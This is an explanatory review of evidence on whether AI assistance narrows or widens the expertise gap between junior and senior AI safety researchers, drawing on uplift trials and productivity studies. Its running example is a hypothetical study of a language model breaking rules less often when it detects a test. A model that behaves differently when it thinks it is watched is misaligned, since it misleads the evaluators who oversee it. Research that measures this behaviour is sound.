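# AI assistance and the expertise gap in AI safety research

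## What the expertise gap is and how it can be measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, by accident, or by pursuing aims that their makers did not intend. Much of it is experimental work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers now use the same models to search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft papers.

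The *expertise gap* is the difference between what less and more experienced researchers can do. Some people expect AI to narrow it by giving newcomers abilities that used to take years to build. Others expect it to widen because experienced people may get more out of the same tool. A third group expects the gap to matter less because AI will do the research itself. People with any of these views may also worry that heavy use of AI erodes the expertise the field depends on. The four views are hard to compare, partly because people often mean different things by "the gap".

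### The steps of a safety project

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a researcher suspects that a language model breaks rules less often when it can detect that it is being tested. If so, tests before release make the model look safer than it is, so the question is worth asking. The researcher designs two sets of prompts with the same tasks. One set contains many signs of a test, such as a made-up company or suspiciously tidy files, and the other looks like real use. Somebody then writes code that sends the prompts and scores the replies, and runs it a few thousand times.

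Suppose the model breaks the rules in 4% of the obvious tests and 9% of the realistic ones. Someone then has to interpret the difference. The realistic prompts may have been longer, so that the model lost track of the rule, or the scoring program may have misread the longer replies. If the difference remains after checking for these problems, someone still has to judge what it shows about safety. A five-point difference in one model, on one kind of rule, could mean that companies' tests understate the danger in general, or it could mean very little.

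Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) catalogues more than sixty tasks in AI research and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI made the catalogue with AI companies in mind, but the invented project fits it well enough. Building and running are mostly *execution*, the carrying out of research that somebody has already specified: writing code, running experiments, making plots. Deciding, designing and analysing rely on *research judgement*, which researchers often call research taste. It is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, design sound tests and read results correctly. The two categories overlap, because working out why a run failed can take a lot of judgement and some experimental design is routine.

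Newcomers usually begin with execution, working on a question a mentor has given them, while senior researchers set the agenda and decide which results to believe. MATS Research, which trains people entering the field, heard much the same from hiring managers and research leads in late 2025. There are plenty of exceptions, but the order makes sense because judgement develops slowly. Researchers can spot a bug within minutes, but they may have to work on a question for six months to find out whether it was worth the time.

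How much judgement a project needs also depends on the problem. On an *outcome-gradable problem*, a computer can score success by an agreed measure, such as the share of planted lies that a lie detector catches. A *hard-to-supervise task* has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of the result is unreliable. Working out what the 4% and the 9% imply about safety is a hard-to-supervise task.

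This division of labour can shift the gap even if nobody's judgement improves. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate how much more research gets done at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, given its report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest model, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the rise in code output and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that gives √8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the job and that the new code is worth as much per line as the old, which Kwa thinks may well be wrong.

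As an invented example, if a junior used to spend 80% of the time coding and a senior 30%, and both now produce eight times the code, the junior's output rises 5.3-fold and the senior's 1.9-fold, so the ratio between their outputs shrinks a great deal. The rise in code need not be the same for both, though, and the result could reverse if seniors get much more usable code out of the same tool. The example is still a reason to be careful with evidence from coding. In a passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic described its speedup in April 2026 as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

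### Kinds of assistance

The lightest kind of help is a suggestion, where the tool offers the rest of a line as a programmer types. In a chat, the person asks for an explanation or a piece of code and decides what to do with the answer. An *agent* works by itself for a while, reading files, writing and running programs, looking at the errors and trying again. The most autonomous kind is the *automated alignment researcher*, an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and iterates on an alignment problem (a problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) with little human help.

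Epoch AI rates each research task on a similar scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 2, a person drives the work and reviews all of it; and at 5, AI does the whole task. In 2026, AI's role varies along this scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, according to OpenAI, people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and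 high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

The kind of help matters especially for newcomers. A junior researcher using line-by-line suggestions still reads the code, but an agent can return a finished plot to someone who could not have made it and cannot tell whether it is right. So findings about autocompletion can be applied to agents only with some care, and hardly at all to automated researchers.

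### What counts as narrower

*Aided output* is the work a person produces with AI, and *unaided skill* is what the person can do or understand without it. The two can move in opposite directions. A newcomer with a good agent might produce a paper nearly as good as a senior researcher's but be unable to explain its statistics without the agent. Aided output is the more relevant measure for someone who needs results within months, while unaided skill matters more for judging who will be able to check the AI's work in five years. Unaided skill can suffer in two ways, which call for different remedies. *Deskilling* is when a person loses a skill through lack of practice. *Failure to form skill* is when a newcomer never acquires a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it.

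Even if we measure only what people produce with AI assistance, the answer depends on how the gap is calculated. *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to AI. The scores below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Senior | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Ratio, senior to junior | 3 | 2.5 | |
| Difference, senior minus junior | 40 | 45 | |

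The ratio has fallen and the difference has grown. If the points are sound experiments per year, a laboratory that used to need three juniors to match one senior now needs two and a half, but it loses 45 experiments a year when a junior replaces a senior, up from 40.

If the points are marks from a panel of graders, the ratio depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If the panel marked from 100 to 200, adding 100 to every score, the ratio would go from 160/120 (1.33) to 175/130 (1.35), and the gap would widen on both measures for the same work. The shift doesn't affect the difference, but comparing differences assumes that a step from 20 to 30 is worth as much as a step from 65 to 75, which is hard to defend for research quality. If work below 50 is not worth publishing, the junior fails both with and without AI, so the gap that matters has not changed.

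Measuring the gap also requires choosing what to score. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of what they produced as well as their speed, because AI changes which tasks people take on.

### The trial the question needs

Comparing researchers who use AI with researchers who don't would mislead, because those who choose to use it may differ in talent, in their projects, or in how much they enjoy new tools. A *randomised trial* avoids this by randomly assigning people or tasks to have AI or not. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in results can be attributed to the AI. Researchers call such a trial a human uplift study when it measures how AI access changes what people can do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is a bit of a misnomer, because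 some of these studies find no improvement.

Measuring the expertise gap requires four groups: juniors without AI, juniors with AI, seniors without AI and seniors with AI. The organisers recruit juniors and seniors separately, then randomly assign AI access within each level. They give everybody comparable work, which graders score without knowing who had AI. The organisers then subtract the seniors' uplift from the juniors' uplift to get what statisticians call an interaction. With the invented scores it is (30 − 20) − (75 − 60) = −5, so the juniors gained five points less than the seniors. To measure unaided skill, the organisers would also have to take the AI away afterwards and test everyone again.

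A randomised trial of AI assistance could show what AI does for researchers at each level of seniority, but it can't assign seniority at random. Seniors also differ from juniors in age, workload and perhaps how well they handle AI tools, and any of these might explain a difference in uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that, before a trial starts, organisers specify subgroups by characteristics such as baseline skill and familiarity with AI, and calculate the sample size needed to detect interactions.

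Estimating a difference between two uplifts as precisely as a single overall uplift takes four times as many people. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 2,000 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It needs about 3,400 at the stricter 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. The median uplift study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had 110 participants.

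A study needs fewer participants if each person does many tasks, some with AI and some without, so that their results can be compared with their own. This design works for measuring what people produce with AI, but it works badly for measuring their skill without it, because whatever they learn or forget while using AI carries over into the unaided tasks.

As of December 2026, no trial of this kind on AI safety researchers appears to have been published. The nearest design is *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2025), a registered trial on researchers' writing, unrelated to safety. Huang, Long and Pi planned to sort participants by a test of writing and literature search, then assign AI at random within each level, to see whether stronger or weaker researchers gain more. The trial is listed in its registration as still in development. Another registered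 trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026), covers mainly PhD students and junior economists, so it has no senior group for comparison.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work in subject matter. In the study, 416 people recruited through an online platform made judgements of the kind that AI oversight requires, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three were right 62.5% of the time without AI help, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with it, depending on the form of help. On questions that the AI model got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from about 36% without help to about 21% with it. That looks like *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output that the person should have checked or rejected. But the raters were not researchers, and Shi and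 colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the AI help may not have caused the drop.

### Why such trials are rare and date quickly

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. Recruitment was a recurring problem. One interviewee wanted practising lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Senior safety researchers are probably at least as hard to recruit, and a trial that replaced them with graduate students could not make the comparison it was designed for.

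People in the control group of an uplift study can get hold of AI much more easily than those in a drug trial can get the drug, because they only have to open another browser tab. Participants also talk to each other, and safety researchers often share offices and training programmes, so techniques for using AI would spread from one group to the other. Some organisers lend out locked-down laptops, or let participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty.

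The effect of AI assistance is getting harder to measure because people increasingly refuse to work without it. METR (2026) began a trial in August 2025 in which experienced programmers listed their upcoming tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others refused to take part. AI would likely have sped up the missing tasks and people the most, so METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. Randomly assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to the AI or no-AI group would reduce the problem of missing tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder and the estimates less precise.

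The AI also changes over time. One team interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was still planning its experiment when it noticed that the model refused more requests after an update. Users change too. A complete novice may gain little from AI today but a lot after six months of practice. When a reviewer asks for the same study with a newer model, the organisers have to recruit new participants. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before much of the shift to agents.

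One interviewee suggested using companies' staged releases of new tools as experiments. A laboratory could give a new agent to a randomly chosen half of its safety staff a month before the other half, and record who was junior and who was senior. It could then compare junior and senior staff with and without the agent with little extra effort, though each of the four groups would be very small.

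## The case that AI narrows the gap

There are no trials on safety researchers, so the case for narrowing rests on an argument and on experiments in other kinds of work. Experienced people know a great deal that they have never written down as rules. A good support agent knows when to ask one more question before offering a fix, and a good programmer can often guess the cause of a crash from the error message. Newcomers learn these things over years, by watching colleagues and making mistakes. But experts leave traces of this knowledge in their emails, code and chat logs, and a language model trained on enough of that material can reproduce a good part of the knowledge on request. The model gives newcomers and experts much the same suggestions, close to what an expert would have done. Experts have less use for them, so the people furthest behind should gain most.

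### Passing on expert practice

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. An AI tool followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. A supplier built the tool by further training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the company's own chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to chats by top performers, so the tool was a very direct way to spread the best agents' habits.

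The company couldn't train everybody at once, so agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how agents' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed over the same months for agents without it, adjusting for time in the job. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average, or about 0.3 more on a base of roughly two. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Similarly, agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. The gap between the least and most skilled agents therefore shrank both as a ratio and as a difference.

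Managers chose who got the tool and when, so this was not a randomised trial, and the agents who eventually got it were already somewhat faster. Comparing agents with their own earlier results removes any lasting difference of that kind. The company had also run a small pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, and the effects were similar.

The chats contain some evidence that the tool passed on expert practice. The similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 without AI to 0.61 with it, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. This rise is larger than it looks, because even a skilled agent's own messages from before and after getting the tool scored only 0.67. Less skilled agents also changed their wording more than skilled ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since the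 topics of the chats may have changed too.

The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening chats by about 14%, compared with roughly 10% for the most common problems. Even novices can handle common problems such as password resets. An agent may never have encountered a rarer problem, but the model's training data included enough similar cases for it to suggest something useful. The reduction was smaller for the rarest problems, for which there was little training data.

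Agents with two months on the job who used AI did as well as agents with more than six months who did not. Some of this gain seems to have come from learning. During system outages, agents who had used the AI for a few months finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. The outages are thin evidence of better unaided skill, though, because they were rare and the data from them cover how long chats took but not whether agents solved the problem.

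### Narrowing from the top

After the tool arrived, the best support agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers became slightly less satisfied. A randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a much larger effect of this kind (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). About half of the trial's 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. On a five-point scale, customer ratings rose by 0.81 points for the agents who had started in the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 for those in the highest-rated fifth. About a quarter of the narrowing between these groups therefore came from the fall in the best agents' ratings.

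Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how the top agents worked. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the top ones spent longer away in other chats when they used the tool, which kept customers waiting. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, but it fits the rise in customers who came back within ten minutes.

The assistant raised the lower-rated agents' ratings but not the quality of their solutions. It had no detectable effect on how often their customers came back with the same problem within three days. This may be because company rules limited what agents could offer a customer, with or without AI. In research, the equivalent would be a junior researcher's paper that reads better but whose findings are no more reliable. A panel of graders might well report a smaller gap between junior and senior researchers even so.

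### Writing, programming and general problem-solving

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or an analysis plan. A random half could use ChatGPT, then a few months old, on the second task. They took 40% less time than the others and their grades were 18% higher. The correlation between people's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Among ChatGPT users, those who had scored badly on the first task improved by one or two points out of seven, those who had scored well kept their grades, and both groups saved about ten minutes.

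Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of unedited ChatGPT text. The gap narrowed because most of them were submitting the same program's work, not because the weaker writers had learned to write like their better colleagues. This is a second way for AI to narrow a gap, and it doesn't require passing expert practice on to the user. It works when the AI can do the whole task better than the weaker participants can. Noy and Zhang note that their tasks suited it because they were short and self-contained and needed neither specialist knowledge nor strict factual accuracy.

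Programming is closer to safety researchers' daily work. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which programmers finished a set exercise 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed. The paper concludes that the tool shows promise for people moving into software careers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three trials of Copilot with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured as *pull requests* (batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

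Only Microsoft supplied data on experience, for its 1,746 developers. Copilot raised output by a statistically significant amount among recent hires and developers in junior positions, but not among longer-serving or senior developers. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds, because two similar gains can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Cui and colleagues call the evidence for the difference suggestive. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot did little more than complete code, so they provide little evidence about agents.

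A trial with management consultants also found larger gains for the weaker half. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic evidence, concludes that gains from AI vary a lot but are especially large among less skilled or less experienced workers. Most of these experiments compare people hired by the same employer for the same job, so they leave out the larger differences between people.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, deliberately studied a wider gap. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, some with little or no education after high school and others who had finished at least half of a further degree. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss and a short report with a figure and a table, and had to reply, explaining what had gone wrong in the business and what to do about it. A randomly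 chosen half had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This gives the four groups needed to measure the gap, with education in place of seniority. The scores below are in standard deviations, with the average of the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

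AI closed three-quarters of the gap. Right after the task, all participants answered questions about the same business case without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated did a little better than their control group, by 0.17 standard deviations. But they were still 0.20 behind the more educated people who had also had AI. (The second test has its own scale, so the 0.20 can't be compared directly with the 0.14.)

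The chat logs suggest that people who put in effort themselves retained more. Those who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task regardless of their own effort, but they did substantially better on the later questions only if they had also worked at the task. Nobody was assigned to work hard, so the people who did may simply have been more capable or more interested. The questions also came within minutes of the task and concerned the same case, so they tested whether people understood what they had just handed in, not whether they could solve a new problem alone.

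### Trials closer to technical research

Three trials of technical work in biology and cybersecurity come closer to research. Their organisers wanted to know whether AI could help novices do harm, but the results are also relevant to the expertise gap.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, either with several leading models of mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Ten participants from outside the sciences each did many problems, alternating between the two conditions, while 47 with technical backgrounds typically did one task each. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of problems, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three.

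This is probably the most striking result in favour of narrowing, but it is easy to read too much into it because the study did not test experts with AI. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices get 10% of the answers right without AI and 42% with it, and that experts get 35% without it. With AI, the gap of 25 percentage points would disappear if experts also reached 42%, but would grow to 33 if they reached 75%. The published result is consistent with either outcome. It does show that a novice with AI can outperform an expert who refuses to use it or isn't allowed to, but few safety researchers are in that expert's position.

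The AI models often scored higher by themselves than the novices did when using them, so those novices would have done better to copy the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as well as they could, so training might raise novices' scores further. An expert might be better at recognising a good answer and leaving it alone, or might overrule the model more often out of misplaced confidence. We can't tell which from this study because it didn't test experts with AI.

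The result was much less impressive for physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks, and a random half of them had AI. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

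So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up question. If so, AI gives the most help to people who already have some expertise, which is the opposite of what the narrowing view predicts. The trial included no experts, so it could not test this. Among the novices, prior experience of biology made no detectable difference to the benefit, but nobody had more than two weeks of relevant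 laboratory practice, so their experience varied little.

The trial closest to the right design is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute, sorting 157 people into tiers by skill, all below the level of expert security researchers, and giving half of them AI. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group.

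Aguirre and colleagues nevertheless describe this as limited evidence that novices gain more. The estimates were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. With 157 people, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the tiers. Perhaps more informatively, the novices' gains were strongest on the first questions of an exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but didn't help them evenly through the rest of the exercise.

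All three trials used models from 2025. Today's agents can do far more of a technical task by themselves, so a repeat of the computer-based study would probably find a larger benefit for novices. The effect on the gap is harder to predict, because experts would have the better agents too.

### Safety tasks that resemble the favourable cases

Imas and Shukla (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, review the evidence up to February 2026 and argue that the equalising result holds only when people get a well-defined task that the AI can do, and when they actually use the tool. Much of a junior safety researcher's work meets these conditions, such as writing the code that sends a mentor's prompts to a model and collects the replies. Language models have learned from a vast amount of similar code, and if the program crashes, the junior researcher soon finds out. On such tasks, AI can plausibly bring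 a newcomer's work close to a senior colleague's.

Running somebody else's published method on a new model is another task where AI may narrow the gap, since the paper and code specify most of what to do. Fixing an obscure error on a computing cluster may be another, because it resembles the moderately rare problems in customer support. The senior researcher has seen the error before and the junior hasn't, but plenty of people have discussed it online. AI also helps with prose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool made agents' English more fluent, with larger improvements in the Philippines than in the United States, and researchers who write papers in a second language may benefit in the same way.

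Problems whose outcomes can be graded extend the list somewhat. A newcomer building a lie detector to catch more planted lies can try ten of the AI's suggestions and keep whichever scores best, without needing the experience to predict which one would work. The score partly replaces a senior researcher's judgement if it measures the right thing, but deciding whether it does is much less like answering a support question.

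The supplier of the support tool had millions of recorded chats and knew which ones had ended well and who the best agents were. Very little comparable data exists for research judgement in AI safety. The field has few senior people, and many of their decisions, such as which projects to abandon after a month, never appear in published papers. Even when a decision is recorded, it may take years to find out whether it was right. A model can still pass on the general caution of experimental science. If a junior researcher asks what else could explain a difference between realistic and obvious tests, a good model will probably suggest checking the length of the prompts, a useful step that some juniors would have missed. But if the junior then asks whether the difference means that companies' safety tests are misleading in general, the model could not have learned what an expert would say, because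 there is no stock of past cases with known answers.

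## The case that AI widens the gap

On open-ended questions, such as whether companies' safety tests are misleading in general, a senior researcher may get more out of the same model than a junior does, which would widen the gap between them. The researcher has to choose a problem and describe it precisely before an AI can help, and afterwards has to notice if the result is wrong. As long as AI can't do these things reliably, the user's understanding limits how much it can help.

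Suppose, using invented numbers, that three in five of a senior researcher's projects are sound and worth doing, against one in five of a junior's, and that AI lets each of them finish ten projects a year instead of two. The senior goes from 1.2 good projects a year to 6, and the junior from 0.4 to 2. The ratio stays at three, but the difference grows from 0.8 to 4. If the senior also gets better work out of the AI on each project than the junior does, the ratio grows too. The junior's bad projects increase from 1.6 a year to 8, and someone has to identify them.

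### What safety organisations report

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had changed completely within three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. The interviewees thought senior engineers were far more effective with these agents than junior engineers. Seniors recognised badly designed code and told the agent what to fix, while juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced and ended up with tangled programs that somebody had to rewrite.

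Technical organisations mostly still want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. But within two to five years, they expect to need fewer juniors for this work and more people who have research taste and can direct AI systems. Most also expect people who create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

Mentors are scarce as well. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. MATS Research argues that AI makes this worse by raising the bar for what a person has to contribute. A plausible mechanism is that juniors with agents produce a lot more code, and those who can't tell whether it is sound need a senior to check it.

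As MATS Research makes clear, all of this summarises impressions rather than measurements. One person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. People who hire and lead teams probably notice a junior's bad code more readily than useful work the junior could not have done a year earlier. The complaint is also about engineering, so it isn't evidence that seniors are better at using AI to choose questions or interpret results. As for the forecasts, MATS has not formally assessed how well its similar 2024 report held up.

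### Expertise in coding sessions

Anthropic measured a similar pattern, though among users in general, in a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude Code to check, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce.

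Claude also judged whether users had accomplished what they set out to do. A *verified success* also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. They reached at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the other users. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software.

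Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led the agent to take 12 actions and produce 3,200 words, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Much of that difference seems to come from the work that experts and novices bring, because it shrinks a lot after adjusting for task type and value, the user's occupation and the model. After that adjustment, each step up the expertise scale is associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output from novice to expert.

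This doesn't show that expertise caused the success, because nobody assigned users to be novices or experts, and the adjustments can't remove every difference between them. The measurement is also a problem because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcripts. Asking the agent to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and passing tests count as hard evidence of success, so the request can raise both ratings even if the code is no better. Similarly, a user whose session goes smoothly has fewer chances to look confused. The looser measure of success avoids the problem with tests because it requires no hard evidence, and it still shows a gap of about 14 points.

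Even if expertise did cause the success, the study can't show whether AI helped experts more than novices, because it has no sessions without AI. Anthropic's figures, in which 15% of novices and 33% of experts succeeded with AI, are consistent with AI having either narrowed or widened the gap. Suppose 2% of novices and 25% of experts would have succeeded alone in the same time. Then AI added 13 points for novices and 8 for experts, narrowing the gap from 23 points to 18. But if 10% of novices and 15% of experts would have succeeded alone, AI added 5 points for novices and 18 for experts, widening the gap from 5 points to 18.

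Part of the study supports the view that AI narrows the gap. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29% of the time. Lawyers and managers probably did not come within a few points of programmers before coding agents existed. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to code, which helps people such as a psychologist who wants to study deception in language models.

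Most of the benefit of expertise also came between novice and intermediate, with little gain after that. Many newcomers to safety research already program well, so by this measure they might do nearly as well as senior researchers. However, a session counts as a success if the user gets what they set out to get, even if that was a badly designed experiment that the agent carried out perfectly. The study doesn't measure whether an experiment was worth running, and senior researchers should be furthest ahead in judging that.

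Experienced programmers also seem to accept more of what agents write. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of research on a coding agent, reports that each additional 6.6 years of work experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. With older autocompletion tools, less experienced workers had accepted more. The finding about agents could be consistent with what the MATS interviewees described, even though the two seem opposed. A high acceptance rate can be a sign of carelessness, but it can also be a sign of skill, because someone who gives precise instructions gets more code worth accepting.

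### Choosing among suggestions

A randomised trial in Kenya provides much better evidence that AI can widen a gap. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. A random half got a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They could ask it anything, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which they hardly used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups about their revenue and profits.

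The assistant made no detectable difference on average. But among owners whose businesses were above the median before the trial, those with the assistant did about 15% better than those without it. Among owners below the median, those with the assistant did about 8% worse. The gap between stronger and weaker businesses therefore widened both as a ratio and as a difference.

Past performance is used here as a proxy for seniority. AI's effect on strong performers exceeded its effect on weak ones by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.48). The weaker owners' loss was statistically significant, but the stronger owners' gain narrowly missed significance. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and, more cautiously, a gain that "may have" exceeded 15%.

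In an early draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this explanation from later versions of the paper, but Imas and Shukla's review still gives it. Strong and weak performers asked a similar number of questions, on much the same topics, and got similar advice. A program that Otis and colleagues trained to tell strong performers from weak ones by their messages did no better than guessing.

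Weaker and stronger owners acted on different suggestions from the roughly two dozen. Weaker owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising in about 51% of their reports on what they had changed, compared with 39% for weaker owners without it. Cutting prices reduces income unless it brings in enough new customers. Stronger owners were more likely to pick ideas that suited their business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives the examples of a car-wash owner who brought in a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers, and a café owner who rented out gaming accessories.

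This explanation is less secure than the main result. The trial randomly assigned access to the assistant but not good judgement, so the stronger owners may also have had more money or a better location for trying new ideas. Otis and colleagues don't know whether the weaker owners could learn to choose better. The trial also took place in 2023, when most of the owners had never used a chatbot of this kind, and the assistant had no information about their businesses beyond what they told it. A current model with access to a shop's accounts might not recommend a discount that the shop can't afford.

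A junior researcher with a strange result is in a similar position. If they ask a model what to do next, it might suggest collecting more samples, trying another model, rewording the scoring instructions and checking the length of the prompts. These are all sensible in general, but a senior researcher may know which one could overturn this result, while the junior might spend a month on the others. The Kenyan owners could see their takings fall within weeks, but a researcher who picks the wrong experiment may not find out for much longer.

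### Outsiders and insiders

Unlike the Kenyan owners, who got advice on their own businesses, most participants in an experiment at IG, a British financial trading company, got help with work they didn't normally do. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes how 78 employees outlined and then wrote an article for the company's website, with some randomly assigned to use the company's own AI tools. Of the 78, 12 were web analysts, who write such articles regularly, 26 worked in marketing, a related field, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists.

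*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports average grades, out of five, for the web analysts and for the two groups of outsiders using AI.

| | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders matched the analysts on the outline. On the article itself, the marketing specialists still matched them, but the technology specialists did about 13% worse. AI still cut the average time for writing the article from 87 minutes to 22.

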